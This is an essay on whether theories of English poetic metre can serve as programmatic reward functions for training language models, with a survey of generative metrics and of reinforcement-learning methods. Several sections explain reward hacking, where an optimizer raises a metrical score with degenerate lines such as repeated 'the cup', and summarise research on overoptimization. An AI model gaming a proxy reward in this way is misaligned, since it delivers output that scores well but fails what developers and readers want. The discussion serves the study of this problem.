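# Turning disputed aesthetic judgements into reward functions: poetic metre as a test case

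## Metre, expert disagreement and rewards: background

Metre is the abstract pattern of strong and weak positions to which poets match the lines of a poem. In English the match depends mainly on stress, the extra prominence that speakers give to some syllables, such as the second syllable of *return* or the first of *evil*. Critics have argued for centuries about how the matching works, and since the 1960s linguists have stated their answers as explicit rules. Some of these rules are exact enough to run as a computer program, which can score verse automatically. Developers of language models already train them to raise automatic scores in mathematics and programming. Metre is a good test of applying the same method to a judgement about art on which experts disagree.

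### Stress and the ten positions

Iambic pentameter, the most common metre in English poetry, has ten positions, alternating weak and strong. In *Metrics and phonological theory*, the linguist Bruce Hayes illustrates it with a regular and an irregular line from Shakespeare's Sonnet 133. Capitals mark the stressed syllables.

| Position | 1 weak | 2 strong | 3 weak | 4 strong | 5 weak | 6 strong | 7 weak | 8 strong | 9 weak | 10 strong |
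|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular line | Be- | SHREW | that | HEART | that | MAKES | my | HEART | to | GROAN |
| Irregular line | PRIS- | on | my | HEART | in | thy | STEEL | BOS- | om's | WARD |

Scansion means assigning a line's syllables to positions in this way, usually with their stresses marked. In "Beshrew that heart that makes my heart to groan", every stress lands in a strong position. In "Prison my heart in thy steel bosom's ward", two stresses land in weak positions, and two strong positions hold unstressed syllables. Hayes still counts the second line as iambic pentameter, and as an ordinary line for Shakespeare. Linguists distinguish metricality, which is whether, or how well, a line fits the metre, from complexity, which is how far an acceptable line departs from the metre's simplest form.

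Some departures from the metre are so common that handbooks list them as licences. "Prison my heart" opens with an initial inversion, a stressed syllable followed by an unstressed one where the metre has a weak position followed by a strong one. Reed College's teaching page *Generative Metrics* classes this as harmless. Another licence allows an extra unstressed syllable at the end of the line. The poet Robert Bridges, in *On the Elements of Milton's Blank Verse in Paradise Lost*, gives the example "Of rebel Angels, by whose aid aspiring", where *-ring* is an eleventh syllable outside the pattern.

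Most lines depart from the metrical pattern. For *Maxent Grammars for the Metrics of Shakespeare and Milton* (2012), Hayes, Wilson and Shisko annotated 4,434 lines from Shakespeare's *Sonnets* and two books of *Paradise Lost*. Only about 12 per cent had a stress in every strong position and none in a weak one.

### Three disputes

Experts disagree about which syllables carry stress. Hayes and colleagues scan "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" assuming that *shall*, *I*, *thee*, *to* and *a* are unstressed. An actor could reasonably stress *shall* or *thee*, which would change the scansion. Stress also comes in degrees. Hayes (2009), in *Embedding Grammar in a Quantitative Framework*, describes a four-level annotation scheme in which two trained coders chose different levels for about one in nine syllables of Milton.

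People who agree on the stresses can still disagree about which lines are metrical. Hayes compares Shakespeare's "When to the sessions of sweet silent thought" with an invented line, "When in the course of serene silent thought", which has stresses in exactly the same places. Under the rules he reports for Shakespeare, the real line is metrical because the misplaced stress falls on *sweet*, a word of one syllable, and the invented line is unmetrical because the misplaced stress falls within the longer word *serene*. Poets also followed different rules, and Shakespeare and Milton each wrote lines that would be unmetrical in the other's system. Linguists disagree about whether there is a boundary at all. Some separate metrical from unmetrical verse sharply and then rank the metrical lines by complexity, while Hayes and colleagues see one continuous scale on which any cutoff is arbitrary.

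Poets and critics have also questioned whether metrical lines are better lines. In his *Essay on Criticism* (1711), Alexander Pope mocks readers who judge a poem by its "numbers", an old word for metre, and complains that "ten low words oft creep in one dull line". The complaint is itself a pentameter line of ten short words, which the Poetry Foundation's editors read as a deliberate imitation of clumsy writing. T. S. Eliot argued in *Reflections on Vers Libre* (1917) that the most interesting English verse came from poets who either took a simple form, such as iambic pentameter, and were "constantly withdrawing from it", or began with no form and kept approaching one. The Reed College page makes a related case for lines that break the rules outright, treating the jarring stresses of "false-speaking" in a Shakespeare sonnet about lying lovers as a dissonance that suits the meaning.

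Experiments with ordinary readers and listeners give mixed results on whether metre makes poems more pleasing. In *Aesthetic and Emotional Effects of Meter and Rhyme in Poetry*, Obermeier, Menninghaus and colleagues (2013) compared four-line German stanzas with versions that lacked the metre, the rhyme or both. Some versions used invented words, which removes most of the meaning. According to a summary in *Language play facilitates language learning*, metre and rhyme raised ratings of liking and emotional intensity. But in *Parallelisms and deviations*, another study that manipulated rhyme and metre in German poems, metre on its own had no significant effect on any rating except comprehensibility, and rhyme had the strongest effects. Metre may well please people a little, but neither result is much evidence of what a critic would value in an English poem.

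A programmer can settle the disputes over stress and metricality by choosing one pronouncing dictionary and one rule. Every line then gets a definite, consistent verdict, though some experts will reject it. This does not settle the dispute over quality, because a line can satisfy the dictionary and the rule and still be bad.

### From a rule to a reward

A reward function gives each output a number, and training adjusts the model to increase that number. The reward is programmatic if explicit code computes it, without a human or learned model judging the output. One of the simplest programmatic rewards for iambic pentameter subtracts one point for each stressed syllable in a weak position.

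"Beshrew that heart that makes my heart to groan" scores 0, the maximum. "Prison my heart in thy steel bosom's ward" scores −2, for *Pris-* and *steel*. The *sweet* and *serene* lines score −1 each, although the difference between them matters in Hayes's rules, so using this reward already means taking a side in the dispute over metricality.

The rule is crude, but it is one of the constraints in the grammar of Hayes and colleagues, who give each of many constraints a weight and add up a line's weighted violations into a penalty score. A higher score means a less well-formed line. The toy reward uses only this constraint, with a weight of one, and reverses the sign. This is a sensible choice for a single constraint, since Reed College describes a stress in a weak position as far more disruptive than an unstressed syllable in a strong one.

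A score used in place of the judgement one cares about is a proxy. An optimizer is any process that searches for outputs with a high score. The simplest is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* candidate lines, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the model.

Reinforcement learning does change the model, making high-scoring outputs more probable in future. A widely used version, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. From each output's reward it subtracts the group's average, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

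$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four lines that score 0, −1, −1 and −2 on the toy reward. The average is −1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the normalised scores are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first line more likely and the last less likely, and neither encourages nor discourages the middle two.

If all four lines score 0, the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups for this reason. Once a model reliably writes lines with no misplaced stress, the toy reward cannot train it to favour lines like Shakespeare's over metrically correct gibberish.

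Many training set-ups add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. Training then maximizes roughly

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{starting model}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drift; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The starting model learned from human writing and mostly produces sense, so the penalty makes it costly to abandon sense for a slightly better score. Not everyone keeps it. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the ground that a model learning long mathematical reasoning has to move far from where it began, whereas *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) retains it.

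*DAPO* also replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, because learned reward models are prone to exploitation. The rule gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. This works for mathematics because each problem has a known answer. A poem has no such answer, so a metrical rule is only a proxy for what makes the poem worthwhile, even if the code applies the rule correctly.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

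A reward that only penalises misplaced stresses gives a perfect 0 to the line "of the to and of the to and of the" if its dictionary lists these words as unstressed. A blank page also gets 0. A programmer might respond by requiring ten syllables and subtracting another point for each unstressed syllable in a strong position, which lowers the line's score to −5. But "the cup the cup the cup the cup the cup" is still perfect under the new rule, and "Prison my heart in thy steel bosom's ward" now scores −4.

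The general warning is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The corresponding failure in machine learning is reward hacking, which means raising a proxy score in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the proxy stands for.

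*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the idea. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another (a policy is a way of choosing what to do or write) can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The repaired toy reward meets this definition for anyone who would rather read Shakespeare than a list of cups.

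Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, no such reversal occurs. Omissions are harmless here as long as all the things left out together matter no more than any one thing left in. This condition is hard for a metrical rule to meet, because the rule leaves out sense, imagery, diction and much else.

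Skalse and colleagues also proved that safe proxies are very rare. If policies can randomly mix different kinds of output in any proportion, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them is constant. The result has limited practical force because it shows that a damaging change exists but not that a real optimizer would find it. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to practice in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. By that standard, a poetry generator has hacked its metrical reward only if its verse is worse than the starting model's. If the verse merely failed to improve, that would not count as hacking, though it does under the broader sense of the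 term.

How soon the damage arrives is an empirical matter, and Gao and colleagues measured it. Human ratings cost too much to collect in the required numbers, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized text against these proxies, and checked the results with the large one. Under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning the true score first rose and later fell. For best-of-n the gain followed the curve

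$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price of drift). The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and past that point further selection does harm. In their reinforcement learning runs a KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better true score for a given amount of drift, a finding they thought might depend on the training settings.

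*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later linked the safe amount of drift to the amount of data used to train the proxy. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the drift or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore justifies only a fixed amount of extra drift. A hand-written metrical rule is not trained on comparisons, and its errors remain until somebody rewrites it.

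Both experiments used learned proxies, with another model as the ground truth, so their curves may not apply to rules written in code. Hand-written rewards can also fail, however. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for several simulated environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

The evidence on metre comes from formal theories, tests of those theories on real and invented lines, and studies of how closely annotators and scansion programs agree. The evidence on optimization comes from training experiments, the verse that released models write, and attempts to combine several scores into one reward.

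## Theories of English metre written as scoring rules

Turning a theory of metre into a scoring rule means specifying the rule's input, what it checks and its output. The main theories of iambic pentameter differ on all three, and two lines are enough to show the differences. One is Shakespeare's "Pluck the keen teeth from the fierce tiger's jaws", from Sonnet 19. Linguists compare it with an invented rewrite, "Pluck immense teeth from enraged tigers' jaws".

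| Position | 1 weak | 2 strong | 3 weak | 4 strong | 5 weak | 6 strong | 7 weak | 8 strong | 9 weak | 10 strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | PLUCK | the | KEEN | TEETH | from | the | FIERCE | TI- | ger's | JAWS |
| Rewrite | PLUCK | im- | MENSE | TEETH | from | en- | RAGED | TI- | gers' | JAWS |

The stresses fall in the same positions, but the word boundaries differ. *Keen* and *fierce* are whole words, while *-mense* and *-raged* are the ends of longer ones. Lines like the rewrite are very rare in Shakespeare.

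### The stress maximum rule

Handbooks traditionally describe a metre as a regular pattern with a list of permitted departures. Halle and Keyser, in *English Stress* (1971), objected that such a list accepts too many lines. Their example was an invented line, "Ode to the West Wind by Percy Bysshe Shelley". The usual list permits all its departures from the pattern, yet they thought few experienced readers would accept it as a pentameter.

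Their replacement takes as input a line's syllables, full stresses and syntactic constituents. A full stress is the main stress of a word, but articles, conjunctions, prepositions and auxiliary verbs have none. The procedure first matches syllables to the ten positions. The opening weak position may be empty, one or two unstressed syllables may follow the last position, and two neighbouring vowels may share a position.

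Halle and Keyser define a stress maximum as a fully stressed syllable with an unstressed syllable on each side, all within one constituent and one line. Under the rule, a line is unmetrical if it has a stress maximum in a weak position. The Shelley line is unmetrical because *Per-*, between *by* and *-cy*, is a stress maximum in position 7, which is weak.

This definition explains why an inverted first foot doesn't make a line unmetrical. The first syllable has nothing before it, so it can never be a stress maximum. A stress just after a major syntactic break isn't a stress maximum either, for a similar reason. This fits the fact that poets who invert a foot in mid-line often do it after a pause.

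Both "Pluck" lines pass because neither contains a stress maximum, a stressed syllable with an unstressed syllable on each side. *Pluck* has no syllable before it, and *jaws* has none after it. *Keen* (or *-mense*) and *teeth* are adjacent stressed syllables, as are *fierce* (or *-raged*) and *ti-*. The definition does not include word boundaries, so the rule gives both lines the same result.

For metrical lines Halle and Keyser also return a complexity count. When a line has ten syllables, one to a position, their procedure comes down to

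$$C = (\text{unstressed syllables in strong positions}) + 2 \times (\text{stressed syllables in weak positions}).$$

Each "Pluck" line has two unstressed syllables in strong positions and three stressed ones in weak positions, so each scores 8. This is high, since the sample lines Halle and Keyser use to demonstrate the count range from 0, for Gray's "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day", to 9. They acknowledged that the arithmetic was arbitrary, and said that only a massive body of scanned verse could show whether each step up should count equally.

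### Stress within words

Kiparsky (1977), in *The Rhythmic Structure of English Verse*, made the word boundary central. (The rewritten "Pluck" line is also Kiparsky's, from an earlier paper.) The input is a tree in which syllables combine into words and words into phrases. Wherever two branches meet, one is strong and the other weak, so a syllable's stress is relative to its partner's. If the partners belong to the same word, Kiparsky calls the stress lexical.

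The provisional rule for Shakespeare is that no lexically strong syllable may stand in a weak position. The rewrite breaks it twice. In *immense*, *-mense* is strong relative to *im-* but stands in weak position 3, and in *enraged*, *-raged* is strong relative to *en-* but stands in weak position 7. In Shakespeare's line, *keen* is a separate word and is weaker than *teeth*, its partner in the tree, so the rule allows it in a weak position. The same is true of *fierce* beside *tiger's*. No other syllable in either line breaks the rule.

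Kiparsky then added bracketing to the rule. The metre has its own tree, which pairs the positions into five feet: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. A bracketing mismatch occurs when syllables that belong together in the line fall on either side of a boundary between feet. *Immense* straddles the boundary between positions 2 and 3, and *enraged* straddles the one between 6 and 7. Milton's "Beyond all past example and future" also has a lexical stress in a weak position, since *fu-* is in position 9, but the whole word fits inside the last foot. Milton occasionally misplaced a lexical stress in this way, but he avoided combining it with a bracketing mismatch, which the rewritten "Pluck" line does twice.

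Bracketing also limits where the stresses of separate words can fall. The early Tudor poet Thomas Wyatt wrote "For good is the life, ending faithfully", where *life* closes a phrase in weak position 5. Shakespeare avoided this pattern but wrote "Resembling strong youth in his middle age", with *youth* in the same position. Kiparsky needed an extra condition to separate this line from Wyatt's, in which *life* follows *the* rather than a stressed adjective like *strong*.

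Metrical lines again receive a complexity score, which is the number of mismatches between the two trees. Kiparsky expected that different kinds of mismatch would eventually need different weights.

### Columns instead of trees

Hayes (1983), in *A Grid-Based Theory of English Meter*, noticed that extra conditions of this kind recurred in Kiparsky's rules for several poets and grouped the same syllables together each time. Hayes concluded that the rules needed a different representation of stress. In a metrical grid, each syllable has a column of marks, and a taller column means more prominence. Every content word has at least one mark, and an unstressed *the* has none. The condition that separates *strong youth* from *the life* then depends only on whether the preceding syllable has a mark.

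Each rule is a filter that bans stress peaks, meaning syllables with a taller column than at least one neighbour, from weak positions in a stated environment. A filter can refer only to neighbouring syllables and to one unit, such as the word or the phrase. Hayes replaced bracketing with the principle that poets match the metre loosely at the beginnings of units and strictly at the ends. This principle holds for verse in many languages, from Sanskrit to Finnish. On this account, *life* in Wyatt's line is bad because it ends its phrase.

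The filter that matters for the "Pluck" lines bans any peak within a word from a weak position, except at the start of a phrase. A peak is a syllable with more stress than a neighbour in the same word. The rewrite fails in positions 3 and 7 because *-mense* has more stress than *im-*, and *-raged* has more than *en-*. *Keen* has only one syllable, so the filter doesn't apply to it.

These verdicts match Kiparsky's, but the complexity scores can differ. Kiparsky's trees give "the keen teeth" and "my love's gain" different structures, and so predict that they suit different positions in the line. But the two phrases have identical grids. Hayes found that in the *Sonnets* both types of phrase are distributed across the available positions in almost the same proportions, which favours the grid.

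### Weighted constraints

The maxent grammar of Hayes and colleagues (the name is short for "maximum entropy") has no rule that rejects a line outright. It takes in a line with its stresses and phrase breaks marked, and returns a penalty score. A formula turns the penalty, which is the sum inside the brackets, into a probability:

$$p(L) = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i w_i\, v_i(L)\right)}{Z}$$

$v_i(L)$ is the number of times line $L$ violates constraint $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of constraint $i$, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible lines, so the probabilities add up to one. "Line" here means a pattern of stresses and breaks, regardless of the words.

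The linguists supplied 87 candidate constraints, mostly from earlier theories. A computer then selected those that improved the fit and set their weights to make the poet's actual lines as probable as possible. For Shakespeare it kept 26 constraints, none of them a version of the stress maximum rule. Three of the 26 largely determine the scores of the "Pluck" lines.

| Constraint | Weight | Violations, Shakespeare | Violations, rewrite |
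|---|---|---|---|
| No stressed syllable in a weak position | 2.94 | 3 | 3 |
| Stress must fall from a strong position to the next weak one | 0.28 | 2 | 2 |
| No rise in stress from a strong position to the next weak one within a word | 2.59 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of weight × violations | | 9.38 | 14.56 |

The published penalty for the rewrite is 16.01, and the remaining 1.45 presumably comes from constraints on phrase breaks. Shakespeare's line has a penalty of 10.83, and the two violations of the word-stress constraint account for the whole difference of 5.18. $Z$ is the same for both lines, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, and the pattern of Shakespeare's line is about $e^{5.18} \approx 178$ times as probable as that of the rewrite.

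This is the easiest of the theories to use as a reward. The log probability equals the negative penalty minus a constant, $\log Z$, which cancels in training methods that compare outputs within a group. A programmer can therefore ignore $Z$ and use the negative penalty as the reward.

### A boundary or a continuum

Halle and Keyser, like Kiparsky, draw a boundary between metrical and unmetrical lines. The best evidence for it is that some patterns are absent from a very large body of verse while closely related ones occur, since a mere preference ought to leave a few exceptions. Kiparsky found no case in Shakespeare of a compound adjective such as *life-giving* placed with *life-* in a strong position and *giv-* in a weak one. Shakespeare used such compounds freely, but always in the opposite alignment.

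Hayes and colleagues base their case for a continuum on counts of violations. No line in their data ends in the middle of a word, while phrase breaks inside the line, a very mild fault, occur about 7,000 times. Between these extremes, they found constraints violated at almost every frequency, with no natural place for a boundary. A sufficiently large weight can also work like an absolute ban, so the gaps Kiparsky found are consistent with a continuum.

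The main practical question for a reward is whether faults add up. In a weighted sum they do, so a line with one bad fault can still score well if the rest is smooth. A line with one word placed like *immense* and no other stress out of place has a penalty of 2.94 + 2.59 + 0.28 = 5.81 before phrase breaks are counted, well below the 10.83 of Shakespeare's "Pluck" line. The same line fails outright under Kiparsky's rule. Hayes and colleagues concede that a serious violation may have mattered more or less to Shakespeare and Milton than their sum implies, and they see no practical way to find out.

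Describing a poet's lines also differs from maximizing a score. The maxent grammar predicts that new sonnets by Shakespeare would contain roughly the same mixture of simple and complex lines as the old ones. The published figures imply an average penalty of about 4.1 for a line of the *Sonnets*. An optimizer that minimizes the penalty would produce only lines near 0, such as "The dear repose for limbs with travel tir'd". To reproduce Shakespeare's mixture, a programmer would have to reward whole batches of lines for matching it.

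A yes/no rule does not create this pressure, because it gives no credit for smoothness beyond the pass mark. Its weakness is that the model learns nothing from a group of lines that all fail.

### One rule for English or one for each poet

Halle and Keyser applied one rule to verse from Chaucer to Yeats. The case for a single rule is that experienced readers seem able to pass from Donne to Shelley without learning a new metre. Halle and Keyser found that poets differ over which syllables may share a metrical position, but they thought this of limited theoretical interest.

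Kiparsky's comparison of four poets makes a single rule hard to defend. Milton wrote the line ending in *future*, which breaks Shakespeare's rules, and Shakespeare wrote the line with *strong youth*, which breaks Milton's. The four sets of rules are therefore only partially ordered by strictness. Wyatt's are the loosest and Pope's the strictest, with Milton's and Shakespeare's between them, and any line that is metrical for Pope is metrical for the other three. All four sets reject the rewritten "Pluck" line because each bans a lexical stress that is both misplaced and misbracketed.

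Kristin Hanson and Kiparsky later proposed a compromise in *A Parametric Theory of Poetic Meter* (1996). Their theory works like a function whose settings fix the number and type of feet, how much a position may hold, whether the weak or the strong positions are restricted, and which property of syllables the restriction concerns. For Shakespeare, the restriction applies to weak positions and concerns strength within a word, so the rewrite fails at positions 3 and 7 again. The theory is attractive because poets with different rules are choosing from the same short list of options, which would explain why their systems resemble each other.

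A programmer could satisfy all four systems by adopting Pope's rules, because each system accepts the lines those rules allow. But the generator would then lose patterns that Milton and Shakespeare used.

### Structure on the page or rhythm in the ear

The theories so far work from the structure of the text. The critic Derek Attridge, in *The Rhythms of English Poetry* (1982), started instead from the rhythm that readers perceive. His rules match stressed and unstressed syllables to alternating beats and offbeats, with five beats in a pentameter. A stressed syllable normally carries a beat, and one or two unstressed syllables make an offbeat.

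Three adjustments handle the remaining cases. Promotion lets an unstressed syllable carry a beat, and demotion lets a stressed one serve as an offbeat, typically between two other stresses. Where two beats fall on neighbouring syllables, the reader feels an implied offbeat between them. The result is either a scansion with the adjustments it needed or a failure to find one. Reed College points out that demotion and the implied offbeat both involve a stressed syllable in a weak position, so they overlap with the mismatches that Kiparsky counts.

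A version of these rules that uses only the sequence of stressed and unstressed syllables must treat the "Pluck" lines alike, so it cannot explain why Shakespeare wrote one kind of line and almost never the other. This is the strongest argument for linguistic structure. A defender of heard rhythm can reasonably reply that a reader can lighten *keen* a little on the way to *teeth*, but has much less freedom with the main stress of *immense*. On this view, the word boundary matters because it affects how a reader can say the line.

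The argument for judging metre by ear is that metre exists to be heard, and that a skilled performer can make a difficult line work. Stanford Humanities Center's *Metricalness and Rhythmicalness* introduces an essay in which Reuven Tsur uses waveforms and pitch measurements from recorded readings to challenge any fixed division between metrical and unmetrical lines. Halle and Keyser never claimed to describe performance, and they warned that their rules are not instructions for reciting verse. A program that scores text has no performance to measure, so in practice it has to infer the rhythm from the text's structure.

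### Klein's objection

Klein (1974), in *Critical Remarks on Generative Metrics*, attacked the whole generative approach to metre. Halle and Keyser had compared a reader's sense of metre with a speaker's knowledge of grammar, which is mostly unconscious. Klein thought the comparison false because people learn metres as they learn a formula. German speakers can tell that a garbled German sentence is wrong without being able to explain why, but when asked whether a line is a dactylic hexameter, they either do not understand the question, do not know, or say no and give a reason.

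Klein also argued that teaching speakers a false rule of English grammar will not change which sentences sound right to them, but a reader who learns Halle and Keyser's rule will start to accept the lines it allows. If so, the rule creates the judgements it was supposed to describe.

The best reply to Klein comes from the details Kiparsky uncovered. Probably no one taught Shakespeare which alignment to use for *life-giving*. Kiparsky argues that even the most technically minded poets are unlikely to have thought about such details, so any consistent pattern in them probably reflects the nature of rhythm and language. This reply works better for poets than for readers. Hayes and colleagues themselves doubt that modern readers have reliable intuitions about Shakespeare's metre, and compare even the most sensitive of them to second-language speakers.

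Klein's other complaint, which matters more for optimization, is that the stress maximum rule accepts both a line of ten stressed syllables and a line with no stresses, because neither contains a stress maximum. Halle and Keyser could answer that poets avoid lines of very high complexity. This would explain why poets avoid the ten stresses, which score 10, just above the highest score in their sample. But ten unstressed syllables score only 5, so a reward based on their complexity count would rank "of the to and of the to and of the" above Shakespeare's "Pluck" line, which scores 8.

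The maxent grammar handles that string more sensibly because it has constraints against unstressed syllables in successive strong positions and against phrases with no stress. But "the cup the cup the cup the cup the cup" has a penalty of only 0.76 if each *the cup* counts as a minor phrase, which is lower than the penalty for most of Shakespeare's lines. Klein did not object to rules that summarize a fixed body of verse, and the weakness would hardly matter there, since no poet wrote such a line. It matters for a reward function, which has to score lines that nobody has written yet.

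### Choices the theories leave open

A programmer first needs a source of pronunciations, and the choice of source can change whether a line counts as metrical. English speakers often move a stress earlier in a word to avoid a clash, as in *FIFteen rePORTS*. Kiparsky allows for this in Shakespeare, who has "the forlorn world" with the stress on *for-*, but only where the earlier syllable already has some stress. If a dictionary gives *im-* a secondary stress, the program may shift the main stress of *immense* onto it, which puts the strong syllable in strong position 2 and removes the violation. Older poets also pronounced some words differently. Hayes and colleagues inferred from Milton's usage that he almost certainly stressed the verb *triumph* on its second syllable.

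Function words are just as hard to score. A dictionary puts the stress of *upon* on its second syllable, so a literal version of Kiparsky's rule rejects "And I will comment upon that offence", from Sonnet 89. Exempting all function words fixes this line but requires a list of them. Whether they are exempted also affects fitted weights. Hayes and colleagues concluded that counting function words in their training data had made the weight of the word-stress constraint too low. Leaving out the affected lines raised the penalties of two invented lines from below 9 to above 20.

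Phrase breaks also need a definition. Hayes and colleagues took punctuation marks as major breaks by default and did most of the remaining annotation by hand. A program without a human annotator might rely on punctuation alone. A generator could then make some bad lines legal by adding a comma, because Halle and Keyser, Kiparsky, and Hayes all relax their rules after a break.

Finally, a programmer who wants a yes/no reward from a continuous score has to choose a cutoff. A maxent cutoff of 12 separates the two "Pluck" lines, but any cutoff strict enough to exclude the rewrite also excludes "Thou dost love her, because thou know'st I love her", a line from Shakespeare's Sonnet 42 with a penalty of 23.82.

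## Tests of the rules on real and invented lines

A metrical rule can fail by rejecting lines that a good poet wrote or by accepting lines that no good poet would write. Chisholm (1977), in *Generative prosody and English verse*, makes avoiding the second failure part of the definition of the task, which requires rules that generate metrical lines without also predicting unmetrical ones.

Anyone can look for a metrical rule's false rejections by running it over *Paradise Lost* and reading the lines it rejects. False acceptances are harder to find because nobody has written the lines, so metrists invent lines that satisfy a rival's rule but still sound wrong. This is an adversarial search done by hand. An optimizer with a metrical reward runs a similar search, but keeps every high-scoring line, however it sounds. False acceptances are the more serious failure for a reward because the optimizer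 can generate such lines without limit, while a false rejection only reduces the variety of its output.

Halle and Keyser used the invented line "Ode to the West Wind by Percy Bysshe Shelley" as evidence against the traditional list of licences. Klein objected that only a line by Milton can refute a description of Milton's verse. Klein also thought the Shelley line no worse than Chaucer's list of trees, "Wylugh, elm, plane, assh, box, chasteyn, lynde, laurer", which Halle and Keyser accept. But the objection to invented lines applies only to descriptions of a fixed body of verse. A reward function is a procedure for deciding whether any given line is metrical, so invented lines are fair evidence against it.

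### Counterexamples made by hand

Testing metrical rules on invented lines is older than generative metrics. The linguist Otto Jespersen took Longfellow's "Life is but an empty dream", which is trochaic and so begins on a strong position, and changed it to "A life's but an empty dream". An initial inversion is harmless in an iambic line but ruins a trochaic one. Halle and Keyser explain this with the stress maximum rule, since *life's* now stands in a weak position between two unstressed syllables. In a footnote they give a version that their rule allows, "Your life lacked an empty dream", where the stress on *lacked* stops *life* from being a maximum. They call this line metrical, but if a reader finds it as awkward as Jespersen's, it is a false acceptance.

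Karl Magnuson and Frank Ryder proposed a competing theory in *The Study of English Prosody* (1970). One of their examples of a bad line is "Introduced grandfather to amuse friends". The misplaced stresses are *-duced* in position 3 and *-muse* in position 9. Each comes right before another stress, so neither is a stress maximum, and Halle and Keyser's rule accepts the line. Magnuson and Ryder's theory rejects it because both misplaced stresses belong to longer words.

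Kiparsky used the method on his own 1975 rules, which ignored every stress in a word except the strongest and made wrong predictions about long words such as *consideration*. He considered repairing them by ignoring a weaker stress only when it was next to the main one or at the end of the word. To test the repair, he took Shakespeare's "Signifies that from you great Rome shall suck" and replaced the first word with *fore-advised*, which has the same numbered stresses. The repaired rules accept both lines, but Shakespeare never aligns such compounds with the metre in that way. Kiparsky therefore gave up the repair and replaced the numbers with the trees that the later theory uses.

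Critics have also cited real lines that a rule rejects. Hayes and colleagues call this a tradition of "debunking" and trace it from Magnuson and Ryder to Marina Tarlinskaja in 2006. Clayton Koelb and Tarlinskaja both found lines in Shakespeare with a word placed like *immense* in the rewritten "Pluck" line, so that pattern is very rare but does occur. In *Hamlet's testimony on Kiparsky's theory of meter*, Youmans (1982) took up the dispute between Kiparsky and Koelb and developed a test based on word order that does not depend on anyone's list of exceptions.

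Theorists have responded to real counterexamples by loosening the rule. Halle and Keyser's first definition of a stress maximum, from 1966, required only that the neighbouring syllables have less stress. It ruled out lines by Chaucer, Spenser and Donne, including Donne's "Askt not of rootes, nor of cock-sparrows, leave". The 1971 definition requires the neighbours to be unstressed, so it accepts these lines, along with any bad line built in the same way.

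Another response is to keep the rule and declare the line an exception. Keats's "How many bards gild the lapses of time" has a stress maximum in a weak position, and Halle and Keyser call it a metrical joke, a lapse of time in a line about lapses. Reed College similarly interprets a break in the metre of Shakespeare's Sonnet 55 as a collision between the poem's claim to last for ever and the transience of the world. These readings may well be right, but Reuven Tsur, in the essay on the Stanford Humanities Center page, complains that such theories become irrefutable because their defenders can call any counterexample unmetrical. He says that Halle, Keyser and their critics had found only twelve stress maxima in weak positions in major English poetry, and reports more than sixty, eighteen of them in *Paradise Regained*. A reward based on the rule would penalise Keats's line like any other failure,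 because a program has no way to recognise a joke.

### Fitting a grammar to 4,434 lines

Hayes and colleagues point out that trading counterexamples could not settle these disputes, because almost every proposed constraint has some exceptions. Defenders could always answer that the exceptions were rare, and nobody had established how rare they needed to be. The problem is worse when constraints overlap, since a pattern may be rare only because it breaks another, simpler constraint.

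They solved this by testing the constraints against each other on the same verse. They used 2,141 lines from the *Sonnets* and 2,293 from *Paradise Lost*. Two of the linguists independently marked the stress of every syllable and the strength of the break after it, and a computer counted how often each line violated each of 87 candidate constraints. The candidates included 17 versions of the stress maximum rule and five constraints on English words and phrases in general.

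Because probabilities add up to one, weights that make the poet's lines more probable also make unused patterns less probable. The grammar can therefore learn from good lines without anyone labelling bad ones.

With 87 candidate constraints, there are $2^{87}$ possible selections, too many to try. One search started with no constraints and repeatedly added the one expected to bring the largest improvement. It stopped when no addition passed a statistical test, then removed any constraint that had become redundant. The other search started with all 87 and removed those that contributed nothing. The test was deliberately lenient, with a significance threshold of 0.15 instead of the usual 0.05, so there was little reason to include a constraint that failed it. Two poets, two annotators and two searches gave eight grammars, and those for the same poet were very similar. The representative grammar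 for Milton has 30 constraints, and the one for Shakespeare has 26.

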